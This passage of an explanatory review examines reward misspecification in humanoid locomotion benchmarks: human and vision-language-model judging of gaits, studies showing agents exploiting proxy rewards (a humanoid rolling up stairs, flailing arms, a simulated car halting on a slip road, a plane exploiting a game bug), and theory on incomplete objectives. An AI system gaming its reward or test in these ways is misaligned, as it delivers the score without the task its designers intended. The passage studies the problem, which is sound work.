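Both raters co-wrote the paper, and although they didn't know which method had produced a clip, they knew the purpose of the study. Their completion ratings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83 over the 24 clips that both saw. The correlation for naturalness was 0.54 over 17 clips. Most of the HumanoidBench ratings couldn't be checked this way, because the 67 clips received only 73 ratings, so at most six clips were rated twice. The researchers argue that most people would agree with them about naturalness ratings this low. That is plausible for frantic flailing, but an outside panel would have been more convincing and easy to assemble.

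The researchers picked clips to cover a range of scores on each task, so nine out of 67 is not an estimate of how often high-scoring policies occur. The ratings cover only two tasks, both about moving forward, and provide no evidence about HumanoidBench's other locomotion tasks or its manipulation tasks.

The more serious limitation is that all the learned policies were trained on generated rewards. A policy trained directly on HumanoidBench's reward would be under more pressure to exploit it, because every update would push towards a higher return. But it would also lose a little reward through the effort term each time it flailed, whereas a generated reward might not penalise flailing at all. Direct training could plausibly produce either calmer or stranger movement. Testing this would require training FastTD3 on HumanoidBench's reward and having raters judge the resulting clips.

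The high-scoring clips also included no natural walk to compare with the nine, although Meser and colleagues had shown with their planner that a stable walk can earn the maximum reward.

### A vision-language model as judge

Watching videos is slow, so the unsupervised methods use a vision-language model to judge the runs. In the searches, Claude Opus 5 received 20 evenly spaced frames from each of three runs per policy. A full HumanoidBench episode lasts 20 seconds (1,000 timesteps at 50 per second), so the model gets about one frame per second, while a person walking takes roughly two steps per second. The frames show whether the robot is upright and how far it has moved, but the model is unlikely to distinguish a walk from a hop.

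The researchers compared the judge's and the humans' completion ratings with the benchmark scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human ratings were off by about 0.23 on average, whether a policy scored low, middling or high. The judge did as well as the humans on low-scoring policies and slightly better on middling ones, but on high-scoring policies its error nearly doubled, to about 0.42.

This result pools all four suites, so it isn't specific to humanoids. The paper also measures error against the benchmark scores, even though it shows that some of them are misleading. If a robot gets a high score by flailing and the judge gives it a low completion rating, the difference counts as the judge's error. Flawed scores can't fully explain that error, however, because the human raters' error against the same scores was only 0.23.

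If the judge does get worse at the top of the range, it is least useful when a search must choose between several good policies. The researchers suggest that this could limit what unsupervised methods can achieve. In their study, the judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which they discovered only when people looked at the clips.

### Does stronger optimisation make it worse?

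The researchers hypothesise that language models, as they get better at designing rewards, "will widen rather than close the gap between score and naturalness" unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

The paper that introduced ERA-S and ERA-U can't show whether stronger methods move less naturally. The two methods, built from a handful of simple design choices, ranked first and second across the 21 tasks compared. But no method, new or old, achieved consistent success and naturalness on HumanoidBench. Nearly every clip received the lowest possible naturalness rating, so a stronger method could hardly score lower. The ranking also ignores posture. For HumanoidBench, it uses forward speed as a fraction of 1 m/s, multiplied on crawl by the share of time spent in the tunnel.

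In the classic experiment on this question, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulated settings, none involving humanoids: motorway traffic with a few self-driving cars, pandemic restrictions in a city, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them and measured the same agents with a true reward. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

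With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those cases it fell suddenly at a certain network size, because the agent switched to a different strategy. In one of the traffic simulations, a self-driving car had to join a busy motorway. The true goal was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. The average speed went up because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the passengers in the stopped car could not complete their commute.

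The other four proxies didn't cause this kind of decline. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting. Agents with larger networks flew better and also earned more of the true reward, which was the game score. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. More capability therefore doesn't always make a flawed reward worse, because the effect depends on whether the proxy and the true goal still agree for the best strategies the agent can reach.

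Another Riverraid experiment is closer to the humanoid case because its proxy reward had a flaw similar to HumanoidBench's weak effort term. The plane was supposed to move smoothly, but the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Longer training first improved the true reward and then reduced it.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were simply poor measures of the true reward. In most cases the two were strongly and positively correlated, even in agents that were exploiting the proxy. Forward speed and an upright posture could likewise correlate with good walking in most gaits and still be poor targets for a strong optimiser.

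Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments directly, but later work is relevant. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) ran automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, some in MuJoCo, and five algorithms. Reward hacking was less common when the reward matched the true objective more closely. This supports the idea that the reward is at fault, but it doesn't test capability.

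Most of the other evidence is about language models. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises several studies and concludes that the gap between proxy and true reward widens with optimisation pressure. In one of those studies, Gao and colleagues fitted curves to this gap. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), treats reward hacking as inevitable when capable models are optimised against imperfect evaluators. Pan and colleagues' four harmless proxies are a reason to doubt that it is inevitable, at least for control tasks like these.

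### HumanoidBench scores in 2026

Learners have improved a great deal since the first HumanoidBench results, so the benchmark is a good place to test the hypothesis. The table gives average returns on five tasks for the robot without hands, after a million training steps. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced one of the learners, MRS.Q, and also reran SimbaV2 and TD-MPC2.

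| Task | Threshold | SimbaV2, original paper | SimbaV2, 2026 rerun | TD-MPC2, 2026 rerun | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crawl | 700 | 946 | 872 | 968 | 966 |
| pole | 700 | 791 | 269 | 730 | 883 |
| balance (easier) | 800 | 723 | 378 | 397 | 475 |
| hurdle | 700 | 202 | 61 | 387 | 182 |
| balance (harder) | 800 | 143 | 136 | 56 | 63 |

Scores on the crawl task are close to the maximum of 1,000, and the newest learner in the table does no better than TD-MPC2. A robot could not score this high by rocking in place, but it might by sliding or thrashing through the tunnel.

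Scores on the pole task have improved more recently. In *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*, the learner FoG averages 893 on pole, and the paper's own learner, DR.Q, averages 887. DR.Q also scores 931 on the easier sit task and 843 on the harder one.

The two SimbaV2 columns show that scores from different papers may not be comparable, since the same algorithm gets 791 on pole in one and 269 in the other. Training settings may be part of the reason. Seo and colleagues note that the original SimbaV2 experiments held each action for two steps, which they consider unusual for this kind of control and didn't do in their own runs. This setting could also affect how the robot moves, because a policy that can change its commands only half as often can't shake as fast.

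Seo and colleagues present FastTD3's results on 39 HumanoidBench tasks (counting variants) as learning curves instead of a table of scores, and its 2026 successors also report their main results as curves. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version of SAC consistently outperformed SimbaV2, TD-MPC2 and PPO on a group of benchmarks that includes HumanoidBench. FlashSAC's networks have 2.5 million parameters, about twelve times as many as FastTD3's, which is the kind of increase in capability that Pan and colleagues studied. *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow* (Wei, Zuo and Sui, 2026) reports faster learning than several other algorithms on the run and balance tasks.

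### Has anyone measured naturalness as scores rose?

These comparisons report returns, training times and the amount of data used, but none includes a measure of naturalness. However, there are a few descriptions of how particular policies behaved.

The clearest example is in *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares the FastDSAC learner with FastTD3 on the basketball task. FastTD3 tried to catch the ball with the robot's hands, then fell over, and earned a return of about 500. FastDSAC let the ball bounce off the robot's torso, stayed on its feet and earned about 1,030. Xue and colleagues conclude that the strategy with the highest return need not match what people intended. The stronger learner doubled the return without trying to catch the ball, much as the hypothesis predicts. But the weaker learner didn't do the intended task either, and redirecting the ball while standing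 is arguably closer to that task than falling over.

*TDMPBC* reports similar examples. Its method, a variant of TD-MPC2, passed the threshold on eight of 14 locomotion tasks, while the original passed one. On the window task, the variant earned a high return by pressing the robot's arms against the glass instead of handling the wiping tool. On the pole task, the original ran into the poles and fell, while the variant moved to the side wall and followed it past them. *TDMPBC* describes this behavior as clever and human-like, although the route largely avoids the poles that the task is about.

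Seo and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, though in a different simulator and on a smaller Unitree robot, the G1. They trained PPO and FastTD3 with the same reward, which earlier engineers had tuned for PPO. PPO learned a natural walk, while FastTD3 learned one with abrupt arm movements that the researchers judged unfit for a real robot. When they added stronger penalties, FastTD3 walked smoothly, but PPO walked too slowly.

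This complicates the argument from the scripted policies, because the reward allowed both a natural walk and a jerky one, and the learner determined which one appeared. A reward can therefore seem sound for years because the usual learner happens not to exploit it. The experiment isn't a clean test of the learner's capability, though, because PPO and FastTD3 differ in many other ways, and Seo and colleagues judged the gaits by eye.

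FastTD3 trains so quickly that researchers could adjust the penalties and retrain without much delay. This makes flaws in a reward quicker to find and fix, provided that someone watches the robot. Engineers who work with hardware have to watch. To train a real G1 to walk, Kim and colleagues used a reward that penalized foot slip, excessive torque and sudden changes of action. The HumanoidBench walk reward has no terms for foot slip or sudden changes of action, and only a weak one for effort.

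A proper test would also have to separate flaws that exist from the start from those that stronger optimisation brings out. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests a way to do so. If the proxy return and the true return are on a common scale, the gap for a policy π is the difference between them:

g(π) = J_proxy(π) − J_true(π)

Subtracting the starting policy's gap, g(π₀), leaves only the part of the gap that optimisation added. Measuring that part on HumanoidBench would mean training weak and strong learners on the specified reward and asking outside raters to judge clips from each. The raters would need a finer scale than the existing one, on which 70 of 73 ratings were the lowest possible.

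## Gaits that score well and that people reject

A language model wrote the rewards for the nine high-scoring HumanoidBench policies, and two of the study's own researchers judged the policies. An older experiment, in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, has neither weakness. Nicklas Hansen and colleagues trained two controllers, including the one that rolled up the stairs, directly on the same specified reward, then asked 46 people outside the team which moved more like a human.

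### Two controllers, one reward

Hansen and colleagues built eight tasks for the 56-joint CMU Humanoid robot. In five of them, the robot has to run down a corridor, jump over hurdles, jump over gaps in the floor, find its way around walls or climb stairs. For these tasks, the controller receives 64-by-64-pixel camera images along with 212 measurements of the body's own state. The other three tasks, stand, walk and run, have no images. An episode lasts 500 steps, but ends early if anything other than a foot touches the floor.

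On the five visual tasks, the reward is proportional to forward speed. Write v_t for the speed at step t, Δt for the duration of a step and c for a constant. The return is then

G = c × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) = (c/Δt) × D

where D is the distance the robot has covered by the end of the episode. So the return on these tasks is just distance in other units. Unlike HumanoidBench's stair reward, this one has no ceiling at 1 m/s and no terms for posture, effort or the feet. A movement that takes the robot 10% further earns 10% more, whatever it looks like.

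TD-MPC2, trained end to end, controls all 56 joints directly and learns to do so from this reward alone. The other controller, Puppeteer, splits the work between two levels.

1. The lower level learns to follow human movement. Its training material is 836 motion capture clips from Carnegie Mellon University, fitted to the robot's body. It receives target positions for the head, hands and feet, and works out joint commands that bring the body close to them.
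2. The upper level receives the images and sets those targets, using 15 numbers (three coordinates for each of the five body parts). It trains on the task reward while the lower level stays fixed.

Each level is a TD-MPC2 model with 5 million parameters. The lower level was trained on both its own attempts and 16,720 recorded attempts by older controllers, 20 for each clip. This training took about 12 days on one graphics card, and the same lower level was then used for every task. Each upper level took about four more days to train.

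Training rewards both TD-MPC2 and Puppeteer's upper level only for speed. But Puppeteer's upper level can act only through a lower level that has practised human movement, so movements people seldom make, such as rolling up stairs, would be hard for it to produce.

Over three training runs per task, Puppeteer and TD-MPC2 earned similar returns on seven of the eight tasks. SAC and DreamerV3, which Hansen and colleagues tried only on the tasks without images, achieved nothing meaningful in 3 million steps. On stairs, TD-MPC2 earned the higher return by rolling up them, which was faster than Puppeteer's walk. Hansen and colleagues call this reward hacking, and the rule about touching the floor evidently didn't prevent it.

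### Forty-six people, ten pairs of clips

The participants were undergraduate and graduate students from several universities and disciplines. Each watched ten pairs of clips, two for each visual task. Each pair had one clip from each controller, in random order, and each clip lasted about ten seconds. Participants picked the clip that looked more natural and human-like, or called the two equal. This gave 92 answers per task.

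| Task | Puppeteer more natural | Equally natural | TD-MPC2 more natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| hurdles | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| walls | 89 | 2 | 1 |
| gaps | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| stairs | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| all | 449 (97.6%) | 9 (2.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |

The counts here come from the paper's table of answers. Its text gives slightly different figures, 4% for "equally natural" and 0% for TD-MPC2. The text also describes the preference as especially pronounced on stairs, but in the table it is weakest there. Neither discrepancy changes the overall result. The weaker preference on stairs is odd, because a robot that rolls upstairs should be the easiest to reject. Perhaps Puppeteer's climbing was less convincing than its running.

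All 46 people judged the same ten pairs, so the 460 answers are better evidence that viewers agree with each other than that the controllers always move this way. A more cautious count treats each pair as a single result, and Puppeteer won all ten. If viewers were equally likely to favour either controller on each pair, the probability of Puppeteer winning all ten would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

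Hansen and colleagues also used torso height and episode length on the hurdles task as proxies for naturalness. At the end of training, average torso height was 85.9 cm for TD-MPC2 and 96 cm for Puppeteer. Episodes averaged 70.7 steps for TD-MPC2 and 100.6 for Puppeteer.

I would not rely on either number. A crouch can be a sensible posture for a runner that might trip, and the episode lengths are averages over all of training, including early attempts when the robot often falls. Puppeteer began those attempts with a lower level that had already spent 12 days learning to move without falling, so its longer episodes may reflect that head start rather than a steadier finished gait.

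### What a vote on naturalness can't settle

The participants judged only how much each robot resembled a human, and a controller that learned from human clips should do best on that measure. Nobody asked them whether the robot had done the task, or which robot they would trust to carry a tray of glasses past them.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the motion capture data either. Puppeteer had the clips, a two-level design and extra training, and the viewers saw only the combined result. In further experiments, Hansen and colleagues varied some of these separately, but compared the results by score and didn't repeat the viewer study.

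The study was done entirely in simulation and didn't measure energy use or impact forces, so it can't establish that Puppeteer's gaits are safer, use less energy or cause less wear than TD-MPC2's. The images came from a camera outside the robot's body, a view that a real humanoid on a staircase wouldn't normally have. Hansen and colleagues point out that the tasks mainly test vision and locomotion, and leave out object handling.

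The study gives much stronger evidence that return does not reliably predict which controller people prefer. On corridor, hurdles, walls and gaps, the two controllers earned about the same return, but viewers preferred Puppeteer in 363 of 368 answers. On stairs, Puppeteer earned less return, but viewers still preferred it.

### Odd gaits on earlier humanoids

Researchers had seen strange gaits like these years earlier. Heess, TB and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated humanoid with 28 degrees of freedom to cross hurdles, gaps, slalom walls and uneven ground (*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, 2017). The reward was mainly for forward speed, with a bonus for each step without a fall, a small penalty for torque, and a penalty for straying from the middle of the track.

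Because the humanoid has so many joints, it tended to exploit redundancies in the task specification or get stuck in mediocre solutions. Heess and colleagues describe the results as "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Training runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that determines a run's chance events) produced very different movements. Some runs learned more slowly or had a lower final score, which suggests that they had got stuck. Others learned as quickly and scored as well despite their different gaits, which the researchers took to be alternative solutions.

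The second group matters more for reward exploitation because a stronger learner might still produce those gaits. On every terrain, though, the researchers also obtained several agents that scored well and looked good, so neither the body nor the reward made a strange gait inevitable.

Heess and colleagues used obstacles partly because they suspected that policies trained on flat, unchanging ground overfit, learning peculiar movements that fail elsewhere. They tested this on two simpler bodies, a two-legged walker confined to a plane and a four-legged robot, by changing the friction, slope and motor strength after training. Policies trained on hurdles tended to cope better than those trained on flat ground. For the humanoid, they report only a qualitative impression of moderate robustness.

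A year later, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found a similar variety of gaits with a much simpler learner. Their policy for the OpenAI Gym Humanoid computed each action as a weighted sum of the robot's measurements, without a neural network. To improve the weights, the algorithm nudged them in random directions, ran the robot with each nudge and its opposite, and moved the weights towards the versions that received more reward.

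This training took so little computation that the researchers could repeat it with 100 random seeds, when most papers used fewer than ten. Some of the resulting robots hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirl. These gaits appeared on the seeds that trained slowly, which made up almost a quarter of the total, according to a blog post by Recht (2018). The researchers treat the gaits as local optima, solutions that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. On that reading, they are failures of training, like the HumanoidBench runner that never learned to jump its hurdles.

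That explanation fits the highest scores less well. Earlier work had counted a return of 6,000 as success on this task. Recht showed four gaits that reached it and thought none of them looked particularly realistic. The best policy had a return of 11,600, higher than any the researchers had found in the literature, but it also had "a very goofy gait that might not work in reality".

The threshold of 6,000 was also less demanding than it sounds. Gym's reward gives 5 points for every step on which the humanoid hasn't fallen, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000. Only about 1,000 of the 6,000 points have to come from moving. Mania and colleagues point out that other papers had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280. A robot could pass the lower one by standing still. Mania and colleagues trained without the bonus for not falling but included it in the scores they reported.

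Recht partly blames the simulator. MuJoCo is fast because it smooths out the contact between foot and ground, the part that makes walking hard. A gait may therefore rely on contact forces that a real floor wouldn't provide, and a better reward wouldn't fix that. *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, the conference version of the paper, concludes that the field's usual evaluations can't establish whether a method solves its intended problem.

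*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected solutions, describes an experiment by Batra and colleagues. They wanted as many different humanoid gaits as possible, sorted by the proportion of time each foot spent on the ground. A proportion of zero for both feet seemed impossible. After they removed the rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low, the robot fell over immediately and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

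### Is an unnatural gait a failed one?

*AI Finds A Way* suggests two opposite views of the hip-gliding robot. One is that designers often leave constraints unwritten because they expect a machine to approach a task as a person would. The other is that the rules they do write, such as ending the episode after a fall, also exclude other solutions that work.

People who defend odd gaits can argue that the task was to move forward, the robot did so, and human likeness is a separate matter of taste. Several roboticists agree at least that robots needn't move like people. When Boston Dynamics announced its electric Atlas humanoid, it wrote that the robot would move "in the most efficient way possible to complete a task" and wouldn't be limited to a human range of motion. Silicon Republic wrote that human contortionists could only dream of standing up from the floor the way Atlas did in the promotional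 video. Robert Playter, then the company's chief executive, told *60 Minutes*, "Don't limit yourself to what people can do, but go beyond," as quoted in SlashGear's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Just Got A Major Upgrade*.

Walking backwards was an oddity on the Gym Humanoid, but Boston Dynamics designed Atlas to do it. The company says Atlas's feet are symmetrical front to back because the robot moves equally well in either direction.

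In *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton argues that legs are useful in a factory mainly because they let a robot carry heavy things without a large base. The robot doesn't need to look human to do this, and one that can reverse itself by rotating its joints has an advantage in a tight space. Popular Science compares this to the history of flight, in which inventors spent centuries on aircraft that flapped like birds before the Wright brothers succeeded by concentrating on lift and control.

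These are good arguments against requiring robots to imitate people, but they mostly concern movements that engineers chose for a reason. Boston Dynamics gave up human likeness for efficiency and flexibility, whereas nobody weighed those benefits when TD-MPC2 learned to roll. Efficiency also means limiting the use of some resource, such as energy per metre. The reward behind the roll measured only speed, so someone would have to check separately whether an unusual gait like this is efficient.

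The opposing argument is that designers rely on requirements they never wrote into the reward. They expect the robot to keep its balance, avoid needless wear, be safe near people and finish ready for its next task. The evidence for these concerns is uneven.

*Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) reports that its humanoid almost jumped as it started to walk when the reference movements didn't include a standing pose. The paper warns that this greatly increases energy use and the risk of instability. In a webinar, Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin showed a humanoid parkour policy with what he calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome", in which the robot keeps taking small stutter steps to reorient itself. He suggests that this makes sense in simulation, where the largest penalty is for falling over. He also calls the policy very good, since the robot could take large steps and jump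 gaps.

Motors that reverse direction many times a second and joints that take repeated knocks will probably fail sooner. This is an inference from mechanics, because none of these gait experiments ran a robot long enough to measure wear.

A speaker in Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics* explains that familiar human behaviour can help people predict what a robot will do next and feel safer around it. Boston Dynamics wants Atlas to exceed human movement, but it also sees a use for imitating it. Paxton reports a similar argument, that people know what to expect from a robot with roughly human abilities, but he thinks they could learn what to expect from an Atlas too. I think he is right that predictability is the real requirement. Forklifts don't move like people, but their movements are regular enough for trained staff to work around them. A robot that flails irregularly is not predictable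 in this way.

Puppeteer trained on gaps of 10 to 40 cm and still had some success on gaps of up to 1.2 metres. It also learned other visual tasks better after practising on the corridor. Both results suggest that Puppeteer learned a reusable skill, but Hansen and colleagues report such results only for Puppeteer, so the results don't show that TD-MPC2's less natural gaits would transfer worse.

A natural-looking gait isn't necessarily robust. In *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation in the Humanoid Robot* (2023), a low weight on imitating a reference walk produced an unnatural gait. With a higher weight, the robot walked well on flat ground but didn't adapt to pushes or uneven terrain, because that required freedom to depart from the reference.

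A critic who dislikes a gait can invent a requirement after watching the video, and a researcher who likes the score can dismiss every objection as taste. An objection is more convincing if the designers would have accepted the requirement beforehand and if someone can measure whether the gait violates it.

### Rolling, flailing and an uneven stride

Hansen and colleagues describe the task in their paper as walking up the stairs, but the reward did not include that requirement. The robot that rolled up the stairs covered more ground than the one that walked, which does little to support the defenders of odd gaits because rolling was not the task described.

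Rolling up stairs also has practical problems, regardless of how it looks. A real humanoid would strike its head, hands and joints against the steps. Cameras in its head would spin, it couldn't carry anything safely, and it would have to get up again at the top. Anyone coming down the stairs would have to get out of the way. Rolling may be a fair result in a contest between optimisers, but it fails as a way for this robot to climb stairs. A machine designed to roll, with a padded shell, should be judged differently.

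Flailing arms are harder to judge by eye because they might help the robot balance. People also swing their arms when they run, partly to counter the twisting of the body. An engineer could test whether the flailing helps by retraining the robot with its arms locked. If it walked just as fast and fell no more often, the flailing was unnecessary.

On HumanoidBench, the objection to flailing is more than a matter of taste, because the reward's effort term, though weak, shows that the designers preferred economical movement. Flailing also keeps the hands from doing anything else and endangers anyone within reach. In an empty test area, the main drawbacks would be electricity use and worn parts, which an engineer might reasonably tolerate for a while.

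Suppose a robot takes slightly longer steps with its left leg than with its right, but walks upright and straight at the target speed with both hands free. It recovers from pushes as well as a symmetrical walker does and uses no more energy. Hansen and colleagues asked viewers to choose the more human-like clip. Viewers would probably reject this gait as well as the roll, because that question doesn't separate harmless differences from dangerous ones.

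The defenders of odd gaits are right in this case, provided that the stride is harmless. One leg might be taking more of the load and wearing out faster. A viewer couldn't see this in a ten-second clip, but an engineer could check the joint torques. If those are also acceptable, the remaining objection is to the robot's appearance, which would matter for a costumed robot that performs for an audience but is no reason to retrain one that moves boxes in a warehouse.

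## Joints and movements the reward does not mention

The robot with the uneven stride could take longer steps with its left leg because its reward had no term for symmetry. HumanoidBench's walk reward leaves much more than symmetry unspecified. Even with head height and torso tilt fixed, the robot without hands keeps more than 20 of its 25 degrees of freedom, including every arm joint. Only the weak effort term and the mechanics of walking influence how it uses them.

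A simpler body has fewer ways to go wrong. In *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, Liu and Lau (2025) rewarded a simple two-dimensional walker for matching a target speed. The walker was a mass on two springy legs, with four degrees of freedom. They used its gaits as examples for a full simulated humanoid, because humanoids trained for speed alone often moved jerkily or lost stability. Besides having fewer joints, the two-dimensional walker can't fall sideways.

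### Small side effects and extreme positions

A joint that no reward term covers can still affect the return indirectly, for example by shifting the robot's weight so that falls become slightly rarer. If the return increases steadily with the joint's angle across its whole range, the best angle is the upper limit, even if the increase is slight.

Suppose a joint can turn 45 degrees (0.785 radians) either way from its centre, and each extra radian adds 0.01 to a reward of about 1 per step. Moving from the centre to the limit gains less than 0.008 per step. Nothing in the reward offsets this gain, so a good enough learner will eventually move the joint all the way to its limit. A larger reward per radian would only get it there sooner.

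A default posture penalty, μ(q − q₀)², changes the result. Here q₀ is the joint's normal angle and μ is the penalty's weight. If the side effect has a constant slope s, the best angle is where the two slopes cancel:

s − 2μ(q − q₀) = 0, so q = q₀ + s/(2μ)

With s = 0.01 and μ = 0.05, the joint settles 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, from its normal angle. A weak penalty is enough because the side effect it opposes is also weak.

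Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this claim. They describe the world by a list of L attributes, all of which a human values, and make these assumptions:

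- The human's utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C is continuous and also increases with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot optimises a proxy that is continuous and increases with each of J attributes, where J is less than L. The proxy leaves out the rest.
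- The robot continues until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could still raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

This outcome isn't always bad. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small example with two features, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, and the possible states are those with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A robot that maximises only x ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, where true utility is about 4.25. This is a loss if the robot started at x = 3 and y = 3, where true utility is 6, but a gain if it started at x = 2 and y = 2, where true utility is 4.

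Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level must be compact. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The converse also holds, so without compactness this guarantee fails.

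Neth considers the compactness condition too weak because it guarantees harm only if the lowest possible values are low enough, which they might not be. He also considers it too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound, although optimisation can do damage under those functions too. Neth's alternative, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If both hold, optimising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were at the start.

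This alternative suits robots better, because joint and motor limits restrict how badly many things can go wrong. But the theory still fits a humanoid only loosely. A larger joint angle isn't always better, so the relevant attribute would be something like the joint's distance from its limit. The theorem also assumes that giving up any omitted attribute frees resources for the proxy, but twisting the waist may not help a robot walk. And it describes the end point of optimisation, while training usually stops earlier. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect extreme positions but can't predict which joints will reach them.

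Skalse and colleagues proved only that harmful policy changes exist for nearly any pair of rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make stronger assumptions, which let them predict where an optimiser ends up. They also prove that two remedies work in their model. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, so any gain in a suitably built proxy is a gain in true utility. In the second, a human keeps replacing the proxy with one based on the attributes that matter most at that moment. This works as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough.

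Neth objects that both remedies require measuring everything people care about, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. The objection is serious for public policy or recommendation systems. It is weaker for a simulated robot's joints, because the simulator outputs every joint angle at every step, so a designer who leaves out the waist could easily have included it.

### The waist at its limit

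*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives an example of this omission. Bora, an independent researcher, used PPO on a single laptop to train a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall. The policy controlled 11 joints, five in each leg and one that twists the waist, while separate drives moved the arms and neck. The robot trained on generated terrain with random pushes.

For rough terrain, Bora removed the penalty on waist movement. The penalty came from the settings for a different robot, which turns by twisting its hips. Bora's robot has no hip joint that twists, so it seemed reasonable to let the waist move freely. The waist went to its limit of 45 degrees and stayed there on every step.

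| Policy | Reward | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| No waist penalty, waist at its limit | 27.4 | 2.8% |
| Corrected | 25.7 | 5.3% |

The twisted robot earned more reward and fell less often. Some of the difference in reward may come from the formulas, since the corrected policy had to meet a requirement that the other didn't. The lower fall rate could be a real benefit, because a waist jammed against its stop leaves one less joint to balance. It could also be chance, since Bora trained with only one random seed.

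The twisted waist is still a fault. It looks odd, it leaves the shoulders pointing 45 degrees away from the hips, and it prevents the robot from turning its torso any further in that direction. On hardware, the joint could also wear against its stop. Most engineers would have ruled out this posture if asked beforehand, and checking for it takes one joint measurement.

Bora's rule is that every joint the policy controls needs either a penalty or a target in the reward, along with protection against reaching its limit. In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for its waist, between −0.7 and 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees either way), and earns

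exp(−(q − q*)²/0.2²)

where q is the waist angle and q* is the target. The target is zero half the time. At the end of each training stage, the average waist error was about 0.06 radians, or between 3 and 4 degrees. With a target, the robot learns to use its waist, whereas a penalty would only discourage it from doing so.

### Drifting when told to stand still

A reward can include the right quantity and still have almost no effect close to the target. Many walking rewards score the speed v against a commanded speed c with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve:

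exp(−(c − v)²/σ²)

When the command is to stand still, c is zero. Bora used σ = 0.5 m/s, so a robot that drifts at 0.2 m/s still receives

exp(−0.04/0.25) = exp(−0.16) ≈ 0.85

of the full score. A policy trained with this reward crept forward whenever the command was zero.

The derivative explains why. Let v be the drift speed, which can't be negative, and let g(v) be every other effect of drifting on the return. Stepping forward slightly might be easier to balance than standing still, for example. The total is

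f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v)

and its slope is

f′(v) = −(2v/σ²) × exp(−v²/σ²) + g′(v).

The bell curve is flat at its peak, v = 0, so f′(0) = g′(0). If g′(0) is even slightly positive, a robot that starts to drift gains reward, and standing still is no longer the best policy.

Near zero, the bell curve is close to 1 − v²/σ², so the slope is roughly −2v/σ² + g′(0). It reaches zero at

v ≈ σ² × g′(0)/2.

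If drifting at 0.1 m/s brings a side benefit of 0.04, then g′(0) is 0.4 and the robot settles at a drift of about 0.05 m/s. A narrower curve, with a smaller σ, would reduce the drift but not eliminate it, and would give the robot less guidance when its speed is far from the target.

Bora's solution is to subtract a cost proportional to speed, λv. The slope at zero becomes

f′(0) = g′(0) − λ

which is negative whenever λ is greater than g′(0). Standing still then earns more than any slow drift. Bora set λ to 1.5 and applied the cost only when the command was zero. Measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

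The next table compares the two costs, assuming that the Gaussian term has a weight of 1.

| Drift | Reward lost from the Gaussian | Cost proportional to speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m/s | 0.0004 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 m/s | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| 0.10 m/s | 0.039 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 m/s | 0.15 | 0.30 |

At 0.2 m/s, the proportional cost is only twice as large as the Gaussian's, but at 0.01 m/s it's nearly 40 times as large.

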